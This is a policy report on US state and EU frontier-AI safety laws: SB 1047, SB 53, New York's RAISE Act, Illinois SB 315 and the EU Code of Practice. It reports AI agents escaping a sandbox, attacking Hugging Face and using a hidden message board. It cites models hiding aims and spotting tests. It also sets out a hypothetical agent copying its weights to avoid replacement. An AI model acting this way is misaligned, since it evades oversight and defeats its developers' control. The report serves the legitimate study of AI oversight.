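In August 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged California's leaders to support the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it created no licences and let companies assess their own risks. They wrote mainly about dangerous weapons and attacks on infrastructure, adding that autonomous agents would make these risks worse.

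The four professors also answered investors who dismissed such risks as science fiction. They argued that if the investors were right, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing these risks. But a company would pay for audits, lawyers and paperwork whether or not the danger was real, and might reasonably fear being sued over a less dramatic harm. Their better argument was that the danger was probable enough to justify testing and precautions, and that being unprepared would be irresponsible.

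Anthropic (2024) stopped short of endorsing the bill. In July it had offered its support if legislators made certain changes, and on 21 August it told Newsom that the amended version was about halfway between the original and what it had wanted. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Anthropic particularly liked the requirement that companies publish a protocol and be honest about it, since nothing at the time stopped them from misleading the public about their safety tests. Its remaining worries included the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred and the risk that auditors would be distracted from the core safety issues.

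In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic based its case on misuse, which it thought might become serious within one to three years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed both the letter and the earlier extinction statement, but the letter mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. The forecast was partly right. Within a year a criminal was using Claude to steal data and demand ransoms, though the damage was far from catastrophic.

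OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. The company supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise. It also said that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI cited Biden's executive order as evidence that the federal government was already acting, but Trump revoked that order five months later.

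Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing rules on these weapons but not to any of the precautions the bill required. Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place for such a law and told CalMatters he probably would not have proposed his own if Congress had acted. In response to the concern that engineers would leave, the four professors noted that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters.

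Investors fought the bill hardest. In July, Wiener published a *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), addressed to the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer replied in August with a 14-page letter arguing that some of Wiener's claims did not match a plain reading of the bill, according to Pirate Wires (2024), an outlet hostile to the bill. Few start-ups could have afforded to train a covered model, but many build their products on models that larger companies give away, so they had reason to worry that SB 1047 would make those companies less willing to release them.

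Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known as the "godmother of AI", similarly wrote that the bill would make developers answer for misuse they could not foresee, and would hurt open-source programmers and university researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it, according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. Meta told Wiener in a letter, described by ThePrint, that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development.

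Meta had particular reason for concern because it published the weights of its main models. The limit on the shutdown requirement protected companies that did this, but they were still banned from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company cannot recall published weights, and other people can remove the model's safeguards, so a developer of an open model would have found it harder to show that a release was safe. Supporters could reply that an open release is riskier if the model is dangerous, and that it would be odd for the law to ignore the difference.

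House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in the August amendments but told the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that "substantial problems" remained with how the bill worked. Votes against the bill in the state Senate rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the final version required less of developers.

### Newsom's objections

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case but objected to how the bill worked. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and that safety protocols were necessary. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, that only the federal government should deal with these risks.

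Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but a law that misses some dangerous models can still reduce the risk from those it covers. Extending it to small models would also have burdened the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect. The April version of the bill had also covered smaller models that performed as well as the largest ones. Business groups called that test hopelessly uncertain, Senate staff agreed that it was unclear, and it had been removed by June.

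Newsom also thought the bill should consider how people use a model. He wrote that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model. That would be a strong objection to a law on hiring discrimination, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the software, but it is weaker for weapons and cyberattacks, because a terrorist can misuse a model sold for writing emails. SB 1047's tests also concerned critical harm from the model as a whole, and the bill did not require a separate safety case for each function.

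Another complaint was that the law might not keep pace with the technology, though the bill was more flexible than Newsom implied. Developers would have written their own protocols, and the state would have updated the compute threshold and its guidance every year from 2027. The $100 million floor, however, was fixed. Anthropic, which cared a great deal about adaptability, thought the amended bill probably placed a manageable burden on companies like itself.

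Newsom's most serious criticism was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Wiener called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to write it. However, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* cites the experts rather than their evidence. The evidence available in 2024 was thin, consisting largely of the steady improvement of models with more compute, some worrying test results and the judgement of people like Hinton. The large trial of novices in a biology laboratory and the incidents of 2026 came later.

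A better reply is that SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence. It required developers to test their models, record the results so that others could repeat the tests, and report incidents within three days. Newsom preferred to rely on guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and on his own agencies' studies of risks to infrastructure. But the bill already required the state's guidance to be consistent with the institute's, and the institute's guidance alone did not legally bind developers.

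Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, all addressing "specific, known risks". He was evidently more comfortable with laws against harms that people had already seen. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not say how much evidence would be enough. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

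Some supporters of the bill blamed lobbying for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the veto showed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Several large companies had opposed the bill, as had former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. But Newsom could have reached the same decision without their opposition. The Chamber of Commerce had already publicly made most of the arguments in his veto message.

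The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, though this would have been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill had received 49 votes in the 80-member Assembly, five short of two-thirds. Instead of signing it, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Li was one of the group's three leaders. The policy-tracking firm MultiState says in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that it was most surprised by how closely the principles in the group's draft report resembled the vetoed bill.

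## How do California, New York and Illinois turn catastrophic risk into duties?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. All three define catastrophic risk in the same words and make large developers publish a plan for managing it. None of them bans the release of models that are too dangerous, as SB 1047 would have done. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto made the case for this lighter approach.

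### "Trust but verify"

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but offered eight principles based on "trust but verify". It argues that the state should draw on companies' expertise because they know the most about their own models. The state should also make companies publish what they know and give outsiders ways to check it, such as third-party assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

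The argument begins with an "evidence dilemma" that the group took from the International AI Safety Report. Lawmakers who act on thin evidence may impose useless rules. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. Rules that produce evidence avoid this dilemma because they are worth having whether the danger proves large or small. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the dilemma to legislators in an analysis of SB 53.

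Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, but his experts counted simulations, scientific reasoning and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They also recalled that oil and tobacco companies had misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do, but said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

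Bommasani and colleagues thought the evidence for loss-of-control risk had grown since the veto. They cited models that had hidden their aims, exploited loopholes or recognised when they were being tested, and considered this behaviour benign for now but a possible sign of future harm. They listed loss of control, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. They considered the evidence of harm from scams and biased decisions well established.

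This reasoning supports a duty to disclose better than it supports SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Reasonable care depends on how likely the harm is, which experts dispute, but a company can publish its test results without resolving that dispute. However, a duty to disclose precautions does not require a company to take good ones.

Senator Scott Wiener adopted the group's approach within a month. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he expanded the bill SB 53 to make the largest companies disclose how they manage risk.

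### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Several of its findings repeat the expert group's principles almost word for word. One finding lists loss of control, hacking and biological attacks, the same dangers for which the group had described the evidence as unclear but growing. The Legislature recorded a "concern" that AI could pose such risks unless developers took "reasonable precaution", but did not claim that AI already posed them.

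The operative text, in AGORA's copy, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
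- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item goes further than SB 1047, whose nearest equivalent was a clause about conduct that would be a crime. Under SB 53, evasion is enough if it threatens harm on the required scale, but the monetary threshold for that harm is twice the one in SB 1047. The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

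Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This threshold protects small companies, but a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a very capable model and avoid most of the duties. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then have to pass another law.

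### The framework and the reports

Large developers must write and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they approach ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to the test results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
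5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that staff carry all this out;
10. managing the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The final topic matters most for loss of control, since companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can.

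A company has to comply with its framework but also decides what goes into it. A developer that set very high danger thresholds and followed a thin framework might break no rule. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a warning from the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 does not prevent this, but a large developer that dropped such a promise from its framework would now have to publish its reasons.

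When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in a system card, the document that companies already publish with a new model.

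A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security from published documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

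SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban largely addresses Anthropic's 2024 complaint that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests.

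### Critical safety incidents and penalties

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
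- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has suffered harm. The Legislature did not define "loss of control" in the Act, so a developer has to decide for itself whether an incident involved one. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

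The public can also report incidents but cannot read the companies' reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary with names removed.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company that takes in $500 million a year, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed at least $10 million for a first violation. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing this fine. But the state can fine a large developer for ignoring its own framework even if nobody is harmed, which it usually could not have done under the final version of SB 1047.

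SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

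These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The criticism is fair, given the much broader protections in SB 1047.

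### New York

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The June 2025 bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December, after legislative leaders agreed to change it.

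The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. It dropped the ban on risky releases. It also replaced an earlier threshold based on the cost of computing power with California's $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Accounts of the RAISE Act may therefore describe either the original or the amended version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also lowers the fines and omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

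The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text on the State Senate's page has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of incident as California's law. Legislators also copied California's finding about catastrophic risks but left out its examples, including loss of control. The binding definition still includes evading a developer's control.

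New York is stricter than California in a few ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics. The legislature also created an office to carry out the law within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office and may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of who owns them and whom officials can contact. They do not have to show that their models are safe, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than a licence.

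New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, without waiting for the legislature. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to legislators. If New York's office uses this power well, it may correct gaps in the law faster than California can.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators included no findings in the law about why they were acting, but the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that it was meant to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

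The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

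An audit of this kind can catch a company that does not follow its plan, but is much less likely to catch a bad plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the auditors' task as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards", and the law does not require auditors to decide whether a model is safe. Still, they may recommend improvements, and a company that published a weak plan would now have a qualified outsider reading it every year.

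Illinois also lets a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules include equivalent audits. California and New York allow this only for incident reports.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 |
| Danger named in the findings | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Catastrophic risks | No findings |
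| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
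| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Staff who work on safety incidents | None | Staff who work on safety incidents |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In practice, a company that operates nationwide will have to meet the strictest rule in each row. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds a rough consensus emerging but continued disagreement about definitions and scope. These three states use almost identical definitions and disagree mainly about how much a company's statements must be checked.

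### How has SB 53 worked so far?

Of the three laws, only California's has its main duties in force. The major developers had published safety frameworks before it passed, as the Legislature acknowledged in its findings, so for them the law mainly made existing promises enforceable.

The first public dispute came within six weeks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report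 published with the model.

A company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely and argue later about what it meant. A court could settle the argument, but only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and no such lawsuit appears to have become public so far. Still, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report.

A second episode is more encouraging. Another Fortune (2026) article reports OpenAI's announcement in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks unaided. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, which is how companies are supposed to respond to their own thresholds. But OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack and may well have paused without any law.

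That attack was a more serious test of SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody had been killed or injured, and no one has reported damage near $1 billion. That left only the clause about deception, which requires a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. KQED takes the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. This is debatable because the test was designed to measure hacking, not whether OpenAI's agents would deceive its staff.

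OpenAI spoke to law enforcement and other authorities, and the public found out because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. The public might not have found out if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network. As KQED pointed out in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but other developers may have had them too. Even for a reportable incident, the developer would have had to notify the Office of Emergency Services, not the public.

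In July, Wiener defended SB 53 as a strong and meaningful law that the governor was willing to sign. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. He has a point about reporting, because an event could count as a safety incident under SB 1047 without hurting anyone. But whether the Hugging Face attack met that definition would have been debatable.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked for changes too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security. OpenAI says its own improvements have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors, which gives the company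 a commercial motive. The proposal would still cover models at the stage when the Hugging Face attack happened.

### Is disclosure enough?

Some critics thought from the start that SB 53 was too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that safety and liability provisions had been traded away after the technology industry lobbied. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was partly right, since a watchdog raised the first alleged violation and SB 53 gives California's officials no power to inspect a company or send in an auditor.

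Defenders of the law see its limited scope as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law leaves room for experiment while giving the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with changes in AI. A 2024 rule on how to test a chatbot, for example, might have been of little use for testing hundreds of cooperating agents in 2026.

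*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 assessment (Ziosi, 2026), is also broadly favourable. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last, and presents the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma, since the information it produces can guide later policy. But it finds that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Officials still have to settle basic matters, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports.

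The people behind this assessment know the subject well but also have a stake in it. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. Another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the governor's group and has since joined Anthropic, and a third now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their call for better incident reporting is somewhat more credible because they are acknowledging a flaw in a law built on their own advice.

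The flaw also weakens the defence that SB 53 gives the state the data it needs. If the point of the law is to gather early evidence, officials should hear about events like the Hugging Face attack. California could close this gap by requiring reports of serious intrusions and escapes even when nobody is hurt, as aviation regulators do with near misses. It could do this without returning to SB 1047's duty of care.

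Better reporting would not satisfy critics who want the state to be able to stop a dangerous release. A company can accurately disclose a serious risk, follow its own framework and still release the model. Supporters of disclosure can answer that publicity, customers and the threat of lawsuits under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place, will restrain the company. That may be enough for ordinary accidents, but the argument is weaker for harm on the scale these laws describe, because a lawsuit would come too late.

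Some Californian legislators now want stronger checks. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it was one of several AI bills introduced as the new session opened, some of them on independent oversight of frontier developers. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside companies building the most advanced models. An auditor who visits once a year could easily miss something short-lived, such as the OpenAI agents' message board. One who worked in the building would have a better chance of noticing it, but being there may not be enough, since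 OpenAI's own staff were there too.

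## How does EU law treat loss of control?

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Much of the Act regulates uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act mentions problems of control only in its explanatory part, but a 2025 code of practice defines loss of control and sets out what developers should do about it.

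### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

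The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or sum of money, so a regulator does not have to show that more than 50 people might die, as under SB 53. It also covers much more than catastrophe, and could include discrimination on a large enough scale.

EU laws open with recitals, which explain a law's purpose but impose no duties, like legislative findings in America. In *Recital 110*, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, lawmakers noted that "international approaches" had identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 also uses the phrase "unintended issues of control". The recital also lists models that copy themselves or train other models. It does not mention extinction, and the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city",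 a whole field of activity or a whole community.

*Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Senator Wiener estimated that the largest models of early 2024 had already used about 10^25. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. The power to designate smaller models partly addresses Newsom's complaint that a law based on size would miss small but dangerous ones.

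Article 55 has required the developers of these models to do four things since 2 August 2025. They must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which has become important in the dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic.

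### How the Code defines loss of control

Article 55 does not explain how to assess a risk or how much mitigation is enough. The Commission appointed independent experts to explain both in a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which they finished in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its Safety and Security chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, had signed the extinction statement two years earlier.

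The chapter specifies four systemic risks that a company must assess for every model it covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, for example to privacy or democracy, but they have more freedom to decide whether a particular model poses them.

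Loss of control here means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Samwald and colleagues list possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and AI that creates or improves other AI without human help. The definition does not require anyone to have been hurt, so it would apply to a model that copied itself beyond its developer's reach and then stayed inactive. SB 1047's definition of critical harm would not have covered that case.

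The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from November 2024, described loss of control as an inability to control powerful autonomous AI, and listed the automation of AI research as a separate risk. The final text drops the reference to powerful autonomous AI and treats AI that builds AI as one possible cause of loss of control. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) divided systemic risks into "selected" risks and additional risks for consideration. It also included performance indicators for checking whether a company had done what it promised, which the final version omits.

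Much of the argument was about which risks companies should have to assess. The March 2025 draft kept loss of control in the compulsory group but left out large-scale discrimination. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that protection of fundamental rights was becoming voluntary. Representative Lofgren had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

Companies that sign the Code recognise the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious danger before the science is complete. They also agree to take current research trends into account when they identify risks. That commits them to planning for dangers that their present models do not pose.

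*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the Code nor SB 53 defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. For example, the Code uses the word "reliably" but does not say how often a shutdown command may fail before people have lost control, so each developer has to decide that for itself.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a coding agent with 5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold but below California's. If the company has signed the Code, it needs a framework, or general plan, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The framework must include a forecast of when the company will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company may draw on surveys of experts.

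Loss of control is already on the list of risks, so the company's first task is to write scenarios for it. In one scenario, an agent assigned to keep a customer's servers running discovers that engineers plan to replace it and copies its weights to a rented computer.

The company then analyses the risk. It gathers outside evidence, such as reports of past incidents, and tests the model's capabilities and propensities, in this case whether the agent can copy its weights and whether it tries to without being asked. The company also maps the steps that could lead to the scenario and estimates how likely and how harmful it would be. Samwald and colleagues accept a rating as rough as "moderate". Experts' estimates of AI risk differ so widely that a precise percentage would probably mean little.

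Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This company might put a model in tier 1 if it can copy itself when someone supplies the passwords, tier 2 if it can obtain the passwords itself, and tier 3 if it can also hide what it has done. Suppose the company considers tier 2 unacceptable without stronger safeguards, and its tests show that the agent is in tier 1.

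The company must add a safety margin to that result to allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in its abilities and safeguards that fail. Because models sometimes recognise tests, a careful company would want a wide margin for loss of control. If the agent obtained some of the passwords in a few runs, the company might have to treat the model as tier 2.

A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, a process that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains continues until every identified risk is acceptable. For example, the signatory could release the model only to vetted customers, monitor its behaviour, or retrain it. It must also protect the model's weights against "insider threats", which in the Code include AI models as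 well as disloyal staff.

Finally, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. The report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must explain why an exception applied. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models, which could give officials some early sign of recursive self-improvement.

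A company can follow a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. It must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and raises no materially different risk scenario. This avoids repeating work for minor models. But the existing model need not have gone through the full process itself if it was on the market before the Code appeared.

After release, outside researchers must have free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

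| What the model helped to cause | Deadline after the company learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

If the agent copied itself to a rented computer, the company would have five days to report it, even if nobody was hurt.

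### What does signing the Code do?

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. Article 55 allows companies to show compliance by following the Code until official European technical standards replace it. A company that follows neither the Code nor the standards must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Signing is therefore mostly a convenience, since the company knows in advance what the regulator will look for. The Code's opening pages state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

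How burdensome this is depends on which companies must comply. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that whether the Code made sense depended largely on the threshold for systemic risk. The drafters had assumed that only a few companies would be above it, and warned that the Code might need major changes if the number grew. The number will probably grow as computing power gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

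### The Commission's powers and first inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said requests for information and for access to models would become mandatory from that month. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

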